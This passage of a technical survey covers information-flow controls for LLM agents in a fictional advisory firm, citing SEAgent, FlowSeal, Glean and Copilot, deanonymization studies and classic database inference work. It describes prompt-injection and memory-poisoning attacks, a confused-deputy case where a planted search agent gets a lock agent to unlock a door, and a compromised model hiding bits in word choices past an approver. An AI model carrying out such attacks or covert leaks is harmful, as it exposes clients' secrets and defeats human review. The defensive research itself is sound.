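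The markers can reveal how many items were redacted. Suppose a plan loops through Bank A's loans in default and displays each one. The published algorithm redacts the item inside the loop but still runs the loop once per loan, so a viewer without access could count the markers. Replacing the whole loop with a single marker would prevent this.

### Keeping labels on stored results

The screen check would be of little use if answers lost their labels in storage. SPA hides stored values from later planners, and a plan can use one only through a *retrieve* step, which restores its original label. If the assistant saves the attacker's invoice on Monday and the user asks it to pay on Tuesday, the account number is still untrusted, and a payment tool that requires trusted input will refuse it.

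Later planners receive a description of every stored result, whatever its label. The planner writes these descriptions before any tool runs, so they cannot quote a file, but they can repeat what the user typed. This hardly matters for a single user, but if the whole firm shares the memory, a description such as "Bank A loans likely to default" would give Carla's planner information she should not have.

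To test the memory, the researchers split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests and planted the attacks before the first request. The results are percentages, and the reuse column covers only cases where an earlier request had stored something to retrieve.

| What later planners saw | Label checks | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks | Stored results reused |
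|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values and descriptions | off | 65.9 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
| Descriptions only | off | 62.5 | 0.3 | 95.4 |
| Descriptions only | on | 35.3 | 0.2 | 89.9 |

The label checks reduced usefulness far more than hiding the values did, rejecting about 45% of runs, mainly for the same reason as in SPA's single-request tests. The test provides less evidence about security, because few attacks succeeded even without the checks, and the benchmark counted two attacks on the checked version as successful in runs where SPA had blocked the plan. The researchers acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of instructions that lie dormant in memory. They did not test whether redaction keeps secrets from people without access.

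### Agents that act for one another

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own rights to do something for another program that has no right to do it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with household agents. A user installs a third-party web-search agent whose hidden instructions tell it to ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before each search. The search agent cannot unlock the door, but the lock agent can, and it does so when asked. A search agent without hidden instructions can cause the same damage if it reads a web page containing a planted instruction.

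Their defence, SEAgent, is a form of mandatory access control. For each request, it records every transfer of information between users, agents, tools and databases as an arrow in a graph. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the paths leading to it against a set of policies. One policy forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many other agents lie between them. The path from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool breaks this policy, so SEAgent blocks the call, which a check of the lock agent's rights alone would have allowed.

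On AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded in 39% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. These figures come from a fixed set of attacks, as Narisetty and colleagues observe of most published protection figures. Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent's defence against confused deputies only in a case study. They switched the policies off in their multi-agent benchmark, so they do not show how much work a group of agents can do with the policies on.

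Much of SEAgent's protection depends on its settings. SEAgent allows a tool call if no policy matches it. A language model proposes the labels for each tool, and people correct them. In a test on harmless tasks, the only two false alarms occurred after the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled untrusted. Ji and colleagues suggest marking Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would remove the false alarms, but it would also make the system trust pages that anyone can edit.

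For the advisory firm, the more likely confused deputy is an agent that reveals too much. Suppose a records agent can search every client's files, and Carla's Bank B agent asks it for recent news on lending. The records agent may open Bank A's file, so the access check passes and the reply includes Bank A's plans. SEAgent would not stop this reply, because it checks policies when an agent calls a tool, not when one agent answers another. Its labels also distinguish only general from personal data, so they do not separate the two banks. The records agent should search with Carla's rights, and its reply should keep the labels of the files it used.

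### What enterprise assistants enforce

Current commercial workplace assistants rely more on access control than on flow tracking. Glean's *About agent access policies* describes the controls in one such product, which combines workplace search with agents. The original systems' permissions still apply, so Carla's search should leave out files that she could not open herself. This works well for controlling what she sees, but it does not control where the answer goes next, so her assistant could quote Bank B's file in a message to Ben. Brewer–Nash also requires access decisions to take account of what a user has already read, which these permissions do not do.

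Document sensitivity labels provide a second check. A Glean rule can remove files labelled "Confidential" from search results before the agent receives them. This is strong protection because the secret text never enters the context, but it also prevents the agent from using the file for someone entitled to read it. The rule also has to match the label exactly. Glean's sample condition matches only "Confidential", so it would miss a file labelled "Highly Confidential".

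Microsoft 365 Copilot has a similar control, which in early 2026 failed Anderson's requirement that the check always run. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using emails that a policy should have blocked. Microsoft traced the fault to a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The labels were correct, and the policy worked in other folders. In a statement published by WFMD, a US radio station, Microsoft said that users had written the emails themselves. The fault therefore let Copilot process emails against company policy, but it did not show one employee another's mail.

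Some gaps in label enforcement are deliberate. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, a label can exclude a file from Copilot in certain Office applications while leaving it available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat. An employee who sees the label in Word may reasonably expect it to apply everywhere.

Glean also lets administrators write rules for individual tool calls. A rule can block posts to a channel called "general", or stop interns from using tools that change data. A rule's conditions can refer to the user, the agent, the tool and the contents of the current call or result, but Glean's documentation describes no condition based on what the agent read earlier. The rule for the "general" channel therefore blocks even a harmless announcement there, but lets the agent post Bank A's figures to any channel the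 rule does not name. Flow tracking would instead compare the text's label with the channel's members.

Glean's rules also fail open, so that a mistake in a rule does not interrupt a company's work. If a rule contains a typing error, refers to an unknown field or takes too long to evaluate, the tool call goes ahead. Glean recommends running each new rule for 7 to 14 days in a mode that reports matches without blocking anything. The trial can reveal a rule that would block too much, but a rule with a misspelt field name produces no matches, just like a rule that nobody has broken. An administrator can tell the two apart by testing the rule on a sample call it should block.

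## Declassification and language models as sanitizers

The advisory firm must send its regulator a report on its clients' loans, and it publishes a market survey with averages from the clients' files. Both documents draw on restricted data that their readers are not allowed to see, so the label checks would block them. *Declassification* means deliberately lowering a secrecy label, and a *downgrader* is a person or program authorized to do so.

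Secrecy systems have long allowed such exceptions. Bell exempted trusted subjects from the star-property. Military networks place a *guard* between a secret system and a less secret one, where an officer or a program reviews each message before it passes to the less secret system. Some programming languages have an operator, often written `declassify(e)`, that makes the value of the expression `e` public.

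As Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* (2009), even a password prompt needs an exception to noninterference, because rejecting a wrong guess reveals that the password is something else. Noninterference also forbids publishing the average of a set of secret salaries. The difficulty is releasing the average without also revealing individual salaries.

### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what they let out, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

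One precise way to state *what* may leave is *delimited release*. The programmer lists the expressions e₁ to eₙ whose values may become public. Take any two stores of data, s and t, with the same public part. If

eᵢ(s) = eᵢ(t) for every i

then the public output must be the same for both stores. With an empty list, this is ordinary noninterference. If the list contains only the average loan rate, any two sets of client files with the same average must produce the same survey.

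If a program releases a secret number h in a scrambled form f(h), and f is reversible, this condition also allows the program to publish h itself, because two stores that agree on f(h) also agree on h. Encryption and hashing can cause this problem, since people expect the scrambled form to be harmless. Likewise, if readers can work out what a redactor removed, releasing the redacted file amounts to releasing the original.

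A declassification policy needs to cover who controls a release as well as what may be released. Suppose a shop may log up to four digits of a card number for each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits to log, four purchases reveal all sixteen. One remedy is to record the data's owner in its label and let only that owner release it.

Policies about *where* information is released require every release to go through a downgrader. Information may flow from the secret level to the downgrader and from the downgrader to the public, but not directly from secret to public. This deliberately drops one of Denning's three conditions, because a direct flow can be forbidden even when both steps are permitted. Policies about *when* information is released tie the release to an event, such as handing over a software key once payment has arrived. They can also limit the rate of release so that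 extracting the whole secret would take impractically long.

### Untrusted data must not choose what is released

*Robust declassification* concerns who controls a release. It requires that an attacker who can alter untrusted inputs learns no more about the secrets than one who only watches. Suppose Ana has permission to send a short summary of Bank A's plans to the bank's lawyer. An outsider who will see the summary emails her assistant, asking it to include the loan terms. If the assistant complies, the release is not robust, because untrusted text changed what was disclosed.

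Costa and colleagues describe their trusted-action policy, when used without the check on readers, as a form of robust declassification. But the policy does not limit how much information is released. If the model misunderstands Ana and attaches the entire loan file, the release still counts as robust because no outsider influenced it.

Endorsement weakens the protection because once the assistant treats an outsider's email as trusted, that email can influence what it releases. LLMbda's endorsement theorem avoids this by keeping secrecy independent of trust. If a system lets trusted contexts release secrets, each endorsement needs as much care as a release.

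An assistant can also endorse text by accident. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page and saves a note about it in its own words. In a later session, the note looks like the agent's own work, and the system has no record that a stranger wrote the original. Louck's design gives the note the trust label of its least trusted source. The agent may base a consequential action on the note only if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value or the user approves that action.

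In tests with eight models, attacks that disguised the origin of a note succeeded up to 68% of the time against other types of defence and never against Louck's. The defence that stood in for CaMeL and FIDES assumed the memory had not been tampered with, so the tests do not cover versions of those systems that store labels with their notes.

### When a model could serve as a downgrader

A language model cannot meet Bell's condition for a trusted subject or Anderson's requirement that people can test the monitor completely. Ordinary software can still make sure the check always runs and prevent the person who wants the information from writing the model's instructions. The firm's only evidence about the model's own judgement is an error rate measured on the attacks in the test.

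The firm has to rely on that rate more for some jobs than for others. A model that rewrites a secret text for a wider audience has to anticipate everything its readers know or can look up. Judging whether a proposed message reveals protected records is easier, because the model is given both the message and the records and only has to allow or block the message. If the model answers questions in a restricted format, software can limit how much leaks even when the model is hostile.

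### Rewriting a secret text

The simplest redaction software masks names, dates and addresses. It leaves other details, which may be enough to identify someone. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a redacted text that still contains "37-year-old", "female", "nephrologist" and "Brisbane". Very few people match all four details, although many match any one of them.

Language models with web search make such matching easy. Anthropic had published 1,250 anonymised interviews about how people work with AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used such models to match scientists' descriptions of their research in these interviews to published papers, and identified the speaker in 6 of 24 interviews that mentioned a specific project.

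*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether a model could rewrite these interviews safely, using 53 that a similar attack had already traced to a person or a small group. Its system, AURA, first has a model with web search list details that might identify the particular speaker, in addition to eight standard ones such as age and occupation. It then rewrites the interview until a model can no longer infer those details, or until it reaches a set number of rounds, and marks every passage that changed. Finally, it generates several sets of replacements for the marked passages and chooses the set that reveals least. If two sets are equally safe, it chooses the one that preserves more of the content.

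Three models with web search then tried to identify the speakers. The last column of the table measures usefulness. The researchers made 4,758 pairs, each matching a fact about a speaker with something that speaker had said, and a model checked how many it could still recover.

| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini-3-Flash | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar details | 26 of 53 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
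| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Anonymizer from 2025 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with a Qwen3.5 model | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

Detailed instructions, which told the model what to preserve as well as what to change, left about twice as many speakers identifiable as brief instructions did. AURA's advantage came mainly from its list of details for each interview. In a version that used GPT-4.1 for the rewriting, adding this list to the eight standard details reduced identifications across the three attackers from 32 to 10, with little change in how much content was kept.

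Random word replacement is the only method in the table with a mathematical guarantee. It uses *differential privacy*, which adds randomness to limit how much the output depends on the original. Here the limit applies to each word separately. At the strictest setting, nothing useful survived. AURA offers no such guarantee, and 53 interviews are too few to show that the risk is very low, because even a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

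*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer attackers on 822 invented interviews. Each was based on public information about a real person, so the correct identity was known. The best attackers identified nearly half of the speakers. The paper then compared defences on 143 interviews in which at least one attacker had succeeded. The table gives the average success rate over twelve attacker configurations.

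| Change to the interview | Speakers identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names and similar details | 62.0% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Remove passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |

An average across attackers understates the danger, since a real attacker would use the strongest model available. After masking, at least one attacker still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews. Kimi K3, an open model, identified more than half of the speakers under every defence in the table. False details did not always mislead attackers, because some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details would also suit the advisory firm poorly, because its readers need correct figures.

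Wen and Li obtained a lower average, 21.6%, by instructing the attacking model not to identify anyone. The instruction can't protect a published text, because an attacker can leave it out. The models also did not always comply fully, since in 37% of the runs where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its search.

Tests that only try to recover the deleted words give more reassuring results. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that, in a trial with 100 queries, a model recovered 1.53% of the values replaced with visible placeholders and none of those replaced with invented values. But an attacker who can't recover a phone number may still work out whose it was.

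These experiments probably overstate the risk for ordinary people. Li and colleagues selected interviews that attackers had already traced, and the people in AgentDoxx had all published information about themselves. Tianshi Li worked on all three identification studies, so independent replication would help. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes a way to measure the risk for other texts. The method estimates how many candidates an attacker would have to choose between, with a statistical guarantee that holds only for the attacker specified in the audit.

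Sanitizing is harder for the advisory firm than for most publishers, because only two of its clients are banks. If Carla reads a sanitized note about "another banking client", she will know without a web search that it concerns Bank A. Brewer–Nash relies on sanitized data hiding which company it describes, and no rewording would achieve that here. A model can suggest edits and a second model can try to identify the client from the edited note, but the result should keep Bank A's label until an authorised person releases it.

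### Judging a proposed message

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* presents FlowSeal, a design from September 2026 that uses a model as a judge. It protects a personal assistant that holds someone's private records while other people send it requests. Earlier defences were instructions for the assistant to recognise requests for private information and ask for consent. The researchers defeated them by disguising disclosures as routine work, so the assistant never asked for it.

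FlowSeal labels records by their *provenance*, meaning where they came from and whom they belong to. It gets this from sources such as email sender fields and document permissions. Ordinary code, called the interceptor, handles every tool call. When the assistant reads something, the interceptor notes which registered records are in it. When the assistant tries to write or share something, the interceptor checks the destination. It allows messages to recipients the owner trusts and blocks those to blacklisted recipients.

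For anyone else, a separate model decides whether the message can be sent. It receives only the proposed message and the protected records the assistant has encountered, not the preceding conversation. It answers SAFE or BLOCKED and gives no reasons. It is instructed to block denials as well as confirmations. If it blocked only true statements, a person could learn which guesses were right by seeing which messages arrived.

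The rule for sending content c to destination d has two alternatives, where ℓ gives the label:

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or judge(c, d) = SAFE

The researchers prove a version of Bell–LaPadula's ban on writing down. After the assistant reads a protected record, everything it writes has a label that may not flow to an outside recipient, as in a session with a floating level. The interceptor checks every write, so a message derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the judge wrongly answers SAFE.

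The theorem proves that nobody can bypass the judge, but not that the judge's decisions are correct. Once the assistant has read one protected record, the judge alone decides on every message to an unknown recipient. The proof also assumes that someone has registered every sensitive record and that the software detects when the assistant reads one. The judge never receives the other person's request, which may have shaped the message it is judging. The threat model excludes prompt injection, so the tests did not include messages written to mislead the judge.

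FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items across eight kinds of attack. With FlowSeal, the assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best older defence. Under the three new attacks, that older defence leaked between 13% and 55% of the items, while FlowSeal leaked at most 2.3%.

The researchers also removed parts of the system. The table shows the effect on one of the new attacks and on the harmless tasks.

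| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No privacy guidance for the assistant | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Judge always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Judge always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

With a judge that always blocks, the system behaves like a Bell–LaPadula session that has read a secret, and the assistant can do nothing useful for outsiders. The real judge restores most of the usefulness with almost no measured leakage (0.5%, against 1.3% for the judge that always blocks). The difference is probably noise, since blocking every message should not leak more than allowing some. Another model scored the leaks, and using a different scoring model raised the 0.5% to as much as 1.0%.

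The harmless tasks did not require any private information. In a separate test, the owner was willing to consent and the records should have been shared. FlowSeal shared 32.7% of the items, while the older defences shared 61–86%. It asked the owner for consent less often, so it withheld many records that the owner would have released. The 72.4% figure therefore does not reflect a substantial drawback of the design.

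FIDES has ordinary code compare the labels before each tool call, so *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* is incorrect in describing it as leaving all policy enforcement to the language model. If its policy required the check on readers, FIDES would block a message to an unauthorised recipient even if the message contained nothing private. FlowSeal lets a model make exceptions to such blocks, which makes it more useful, but the model may decide wrongly.

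That may be a good tradeoff for someone's calendar, but a competitor seeking Bank A's loan file could try many messages, and the judge examines each one separately. The researchers acknowledge that someone could split a protected fact across several messages that each look harmless. They also report that the judge's most common mistake is missing a paraphrase.

### Restricted answers and leakage budgets

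FIDES can limit a release without relying on a model's judgement. It adds a *type* to each label, which records the format of the data. The types form a lattice ordered by how much information they can hold:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A bool is a yes-or-no answer, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. A complete label is a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ is the type. The join works on each part separately:

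(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂)

Suppose the quarantined model reads Bank A's file and answers a yes-or-no question. The answer keeps the file's reader list, but its type is bool, so a policy can allow it to leave while blocking a string with the same reader list. The software enforces the format through *constrained decoding*, which lets the model choose only tokens that fit. This prevents a planted instruction from making the model write a sentence, but the instruction could still make it give the wrong answer or use its yes or no to signal something else in the file.

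An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. A ten-digit account number has 10¹⁰ possible values, or log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33.2 bits. Carla could ask whether the number is at least 5,000,000,000, and then keep halving the range that remains. Thirty-three answers can distinguish only 2³³ ≈ 8.6 billion numbers, but 34 can distinguish about 17.2 billion, so 34 answers always reveal the account number.

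Each of the 34 answers satisfies the policy. Because bool ⊔ bool = bool, a context with 34 answers has the same type as a context with one. Lattice labels can describe the most permissive format used so far, but not the number of answers.

The firm therefore needs a *leakage budget*, a counter that covers every answer drawn from the same secret. If the answers have N₁ to Nₖ possible values, the software allows them only while

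log₂ N₁ + … + log₂ Nₖ ≤ B

With a budget B of 10 bits, Carla could narrow the account number down to about 9.8 million possibilities. The budget has to cover all her conversations and those of any colleagues who might share their answers. It also has to count refusals, because a question that can produce "yes", "no" or a refusal has three outcomes, and 21 such questions could reveal the number. Costa and colleagues say that their planning loop could easily keep a history of labelled actions and check conditions on it. That history could include a count of the bits used.

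A budget that counts one bit per answer can be too strict, because it treats every question as if it halved the range of possible values. If Carla asks whether the account number is exactly 4,071,553,920, the answer is almost certainly "no" and gives her very little information. Finding the number through such guesses would take about five billion attempts on average. Sabelfeld and Sands make the same point about equality tests, which can eventually reveal a whole secret, but only very slowly.

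It can also be too permissive, because it measures the amount of information and not its importance. Whether Bank A will stop lending this quarter is a single bit, but it may be the most valuable fact in the file. The firm therefore has to decide which questions the assistant may answer, as well as how many.

### Approving one message or making a standing exception

A person can approve each release separately, or the firm can write a rule that permits a certain kind of release in advance. Kolluri and colleagues chose separate approvals for PRUDENTIA. The person approving a message can see its text and recipient, which the firm cannot anticipate when it writes a general rule.

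An approval should permit only the message that the person saw. In Louck's design, the user's approval produces a single-use token that records the tool, the value that matters (such as the recipient), the amount, a time and a random number. If any of these changes before the action runs, the token is invalid. For a confidential message, the token would also have to cover the exact text.

FlowSeal defines consent less carefully. When the owner agrees to share certain records, the recipient's label rises for those records, but the recipient also joins the group of trusted people, to whom the general rule always lets the assistant write. Read literally, this means that consent to share one record permits the assistant to send the recipient everything. An implementation should keep permission for each record separate.

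The main weakness of separate approvals is *confirmation fatigue*, which Kolluri and colleagues warn about. Users who see too many prompts start approving them without reading. An attacker may also influence what the prompt displays, so the researchers suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data. Even an attentive reader can miss information hidden in the choice of words. If a compromised model chooses between two synonyms in twenty places, it can hide 20 bits in a message that looks harmless.

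A standing exception avoids repeated prompts, and the firm can examine it carefully before anyone uses it. But it also applies to cases nobody considered. It works best when the release is narrow enough to define exactly, as with the firm's market survey. A paragraph about Bank A for the regulator is better approved separately.

| | Paragraph for the regulator | Average in the market survey |
|---|---|---|
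| What | this exact text | the average loan rate and nothing else |
| Who | a partner with authority over Bank A's data | the compliance department, in advance |
| Where | the approval screen | one program that calculates the average |
| When | once, today | at the end of each quarter |

The program that computes the average can be a trusted subject in Bell's sense, because it is a few lines of ordinary code that someone can read and test. A language model can then write the survey in a new conversation that contains only public documents and the released average. Nothing it writes can reveal more about the files than the average does. With only two banks, however, Carla could double the average, subtract Bank B's rate and get Bank A's.

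## Inference and aggregation: when the whole is more secret than its parts

Carla can work out Bank A's loan rate from a published average because she already knows Bank B's rate. A label check would not stop her, since she is allowed to read both numbers. Database researchers ran into this difficulty in the 1980s and 1990s while trying to build databases for users with different clearances, and they split it into two problems.

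*NCSC Technical Report*, a mid-1990s survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, defines *inference* as deducing more secret information from less secret data. *Aggregation* arises when an organisation treats a collection as more secret than any item in it. The usual example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, in which every entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified.

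Inference is therefore a weakness, and aggregation is a policy that organisations often adopt to make some inferences harder. The agency might want to hide its total staff, the size of one department or the names of a few specialists. Ashby and colleagues argue that it has to decide which of these to hide before it can write a sensible rule.

Inference also differs from a covert channel, in which a program with access to the secret sends a signal. Carla's subtraction uses only data she is allowed to read, and it would work even if Bank A's rate had never been on the computer. A better reference monitor doesn't help. Ashby and colleagues note that a system with the top rating under the US Defense Department's criteria is no more effective against inference than one with a lower rating, because the weakness comes from the data and its labels.

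### Ten Public labels

Combining data gives it the join of the labels involved, and joining a label with itself changes nothing:

Public ⊔ Public ⊔ … ⊔ Public = Public

The result is the same for ten directory entries or ten thousand, because a join cannot count. An aggregation policy needs a function ℓ that assigns a label to a whole set of items. Lin, who had also criticised Brewer and Nash's conflict classes, located the problem wherever that label differs from the join:

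ℓ({x₁, …, xₙ}) ≠ ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

For the directory, the left side is higher. It can also be lower, as when a firm may publish the average of secret salaries.

Some aggregates are sensitive because they link two kinds of data. Employee names and a list of salaries may both be public, while which salary belongs to whom is secret. Researchers called this *data association*. A fairly clean remedy is to move the link into a separate table with a higher label. If the advisory firm labels its project code names and client names Internal, and the table that matches them Confidential, any answer that uses the table becomes Confidential through the ordinary join of labels.

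The directory is an example of *cardinal aggregation*, in which the sensitivity comes from having many items of the same kind. Another example is a list of failed circuits in a network. An attacker learns little from one failure, but may learn from the full list that the network temporarily depends on a single link. No table holds the sensitive part, so it can't be moved elsewhere.

Alternatively, if more than 300 of 1,000 entries would be sensitive, the owner can divide the data into ten blocks of 100 and give each user three. A user who needs a number from a fourth block then cannot get it. Choosing the limit is also hard, because nobody can say exactly how many entries reveal the secret. Some researchers consider such policies fundamentally unsound, but Ashby and colleagues explain that organisations keep them because people need individual phone numbers to do their jobs, so classifying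 every entry would cost too much.

When the sensitive combinations are known, raising the labels of a few items can be enough to protect them. Lin's method finds a set of items that includes at least one from every combination. If the combinations are {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H}, raising either A and F or C and F leaves no complete combination at the lower level. The owner can choose whichever pair is less useful to ordinary readers.

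### Classification rules and two versions of a record

Multilevel databases of the period used *classification constraints*, rules that assign a label to each value on entry. For example, a rule could assign the label Confidential to every project description that mentions a merger. The rules have to be complete, so that every value gets a label, and consistent, so that no value gets two. An inconsistency can point to a possible inference, because it means the same fact is available at two levels.

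If a low-level fact reveals a secret, the designer can raise the fact's label, unless the fact is already public or the law requires its publication. Raising a label can also make a new inference possible. Even for one well-defined kind of dependency between columns, finding the labels that keep the most data available is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

A database can also reveal a secret through the way it handles a new entry. Jajodia and Sandhu (1994), in *Solutions to the Polyinstantiation Problem*, illustrate this with a table of starships and their destinations. One ship has the public destination Talos and the secret destination Rigel, and a problem arises whichever is entered first.

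| New entry | If the database refuses it | If the database overwrites the old value |
|---|---|---|
| A secret user enters Rigel where Talos stands | nobody can store the secret destination | public users notice that Talos has gone |
| A public user enters Talos where Rigel stands, unseen | the refusal reveals that a secret value exists | the secret destination is lost |

*Polyinstantiation* avoids all four outcomes by keeping both versions, each with its own label. Public users see only Talos. The term *polyinstantiation* comes from SeaView, a multilevel database that SRI International and Gemini Computers designed for the US Air Force.

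Users with more clearance see two rows for one ship and cannot tell from the table whether Talos is a cover story, an outdated entry or the destination of a different ship with the same name. If the destination and the objective each have a public and a secret value, one ship can have four rows, one for each combination.

An assistant would face the same confusion. Suppose the firm's Internal calendar calls a meeting with Bank A routine, as a cover story, while a Confidential entry calls it an emergency. An Internal session retrieves only the cover story. A Confidential session retrieves both versions, and the model may repeat the cover story as fact unless the software indicates which version is true. The cover story also has to agree with every other document that an Internal session can search. Some models in the AgentDoxx experiments detected false details, so a careless cover story might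 soon be exposed.

### Searching for channels in advance

An *inference channel* is a way to deduce a secret from permitted data. SRI built DISSECT, a tool that looks for these channels in a database's design before anyone enters data. It searches for two tables connected both by a link with a high label and by a chain of links with low labels. If both connections express the same relationship, a user can follow the low-labelled chain to learn what the high label was meant to hide.

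Suppose the firm keeps secret which partner advises on which takeover. Staff can see the partners' calendars, which list the room and time of each meeting, and the visitor log, which lists each guest's company, room and time. By matching rooms and times, they can link partners to companies. DISSECT could find this path and suggest the least disruptive labels to raise, but a person would still have to judge whether a shared meeting reveals an assignment.

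The tool can follow only the links in the design. Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, give an example where the user supplies the missing link. A table lists ships and their weapons, and a user is allowed to see only some rows. If the user knows that every warship carries the same set of weapons, the user can work out the hidden rows from the visible ones.

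A designer who knows this rule can include it in the analysis, but nobody can list everything else that users know, such as their colleagues' habits, last week's news and common sense. Ashby and colleagues conclude that no general solution is possible, because no system can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning. Even with a fixed set of logical rules, a program that can confirm when a secret follows from the permitted facts may run forever when it does not.

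Their survey also contains a more hopeful argument, that a database does not have to reproduce a user's reasoning if it contains both the starting point and the secret. It can check whether the secret value always accompanies the permitted one. If it sometimes doesn't, no valid chain of reasoning can lead from one to the other, whatever the user knows. This works for conclusions that follow with certainty, but a pattern that holds in 95% of rows fails the check and still allows a very good guess. The check also needs both facts in columns, which rules out most of what is in a loan file.

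### The total of ten salaries minus the total of nine

Other remedies watch the questions as they arrive. Suppose the firm's salaries are secret, but its assistant may state the total for any group of at least five people. Carla asks for the total pay of a ten-person team and gets 612,000. She then asks for the total of those who joined the team before May and gets 548,000. Ben is the only one who joined later, so his salary is

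612,000 − 548,000 = 64,000

Both groups satisfy the rule. A higher minimum wouldn't stop her if she could still find two large groups that differ by one person. Dorothy Denning and colleagues called such sequences of queries *trackers*, and showed in the 1970s that an attacker can always use them to recover the answers that a restriction on queries was meant to withhold.

*Secure Databases* (1979) uses two sets to describe the general problem. One contains what a user must not know, and the other contains what the user does know, including facts that were never in the database. Each answer enlarges the second set, and security fails when the two sets overlap.

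An auditor can check for this overlap before answering. It represents each total as a row with a 1 for everyone included and a 0 for everyone left out. With Ben in the last position, Carla's two questions are

(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)
(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0)

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves a single 1, in Ben's position, so the auditor refuses the second question. In general, it refuses a total if some combination of the rows so far would isolate one person. The check uses only who is in each group, not what they earn, so a refusal reveals nothing about the amounts.

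This auditor catches exact answers but not close estimates. If everyone at the firm earns at least 40,000 and five people together earn 200,500, none of them can earn more than 40,500. Rounding helps against subtraction. If the assistant rounds totals to the nearest 10,000, Carla gets 610,000 and 550,000, and can conclude only that Ben earns between about 50,000 and 70,000. The US Census Bureau has used rounding, random noise and sampling in this way, but on fixed files prepared for publication. In a working database, such changes make the data less accurate for everyone.

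Researchers also tried to track how much of a sensitive collection users had already received. LOCK Data Views, a secure database project, recorded which files it had used to answer users with low clearance. Once those users had received enough to make up a sensitive collection, the system could raise the label of the next result. Motro, Marks and Jajodia proposed counting the distinct records each user had seen. Their method also recognised equivalent descriptions. For example, if everyone in Division A works in Building 1 and the building's staff list is sensitive, questions about the division's staff count too.

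These methods depend on a complete history of each user's questions. If the system deletes old records, a user can wait for the deletion and then ask the question that the earlier records would have blocked. Two users can also combine their answers. If Ana asks for the total of ten salaries and Carla asks for the total of nine of them, they can subtract to find the tenth. A single history for the whole firm would prevent this, but one employee's questions could then block other employees from asking theirs.

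### The Chinese Wall as a rule about combinations

Brewer–Nash also restricts a combination, since an analyst may read Bank A's files or Bank B's but not both. In 1990 Catherine Meadows extended the model to cover aggregation in general. Meadows, in *Applications of Lattices to Computer Security*, starts with a set D of separate datasets, a lattice of labels, and a function ℓ that labels every subset of D. Adding data may never lower the label:

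if H ⊆ J, then ℓ(H) ⊑ ℓ(J)

For the advisory firm, let A, B and O be the datasets of Bank A, Bank B and Oil Company A. Any set that contains both A and B has the label Nobody, and every other set has the lower label Analyst. The firm could also add a label between the two, which the 1989 model lacks, to let a compliance officer read both banks' files.

The function ℓ also determines where data may be copied. Data from H may flow into K if, for every set J of datasets,

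ℓ(H ∪ J) ⊑ ℓ(K ∪ J)

Here J stands for whatever else a reader of K might have read. Suppose Ana wants to copy from Bank A's file into the oil company's. If J = {B}, the left side, for {A, B}, is Nobody, and the right side, for {O, B}, is Analyst. The condition therefore forbids the copy, as Brewer and Nash's write rule does. Carla reads both the oil company's files and Bank B's, so the copy would let her read information from both banks.

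Copying from the oil company's file into Bank A's passes the test for every J, so Meadows's condition allows it. The oil company has no competitor among the firm's clients, so any analyst could have read its file anyway. Brewer and Nash's write rule, which keeps each client's information in its own dataset, would forbid the copy. If the firm took on a second oil company, Meadows's condition would forbid it too.

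Meadows proves that this is the most permissive safe policy. A policy is safe if data never flows to a lower label and any two sets that may each flow into K may also flow into K together. The drawback is the number of subsets, which for twenty clients is 2²⁰, or about a million. The best known method for constructing the policy takes exponential time. A firm with simple conflict classes does not need to list every subset.

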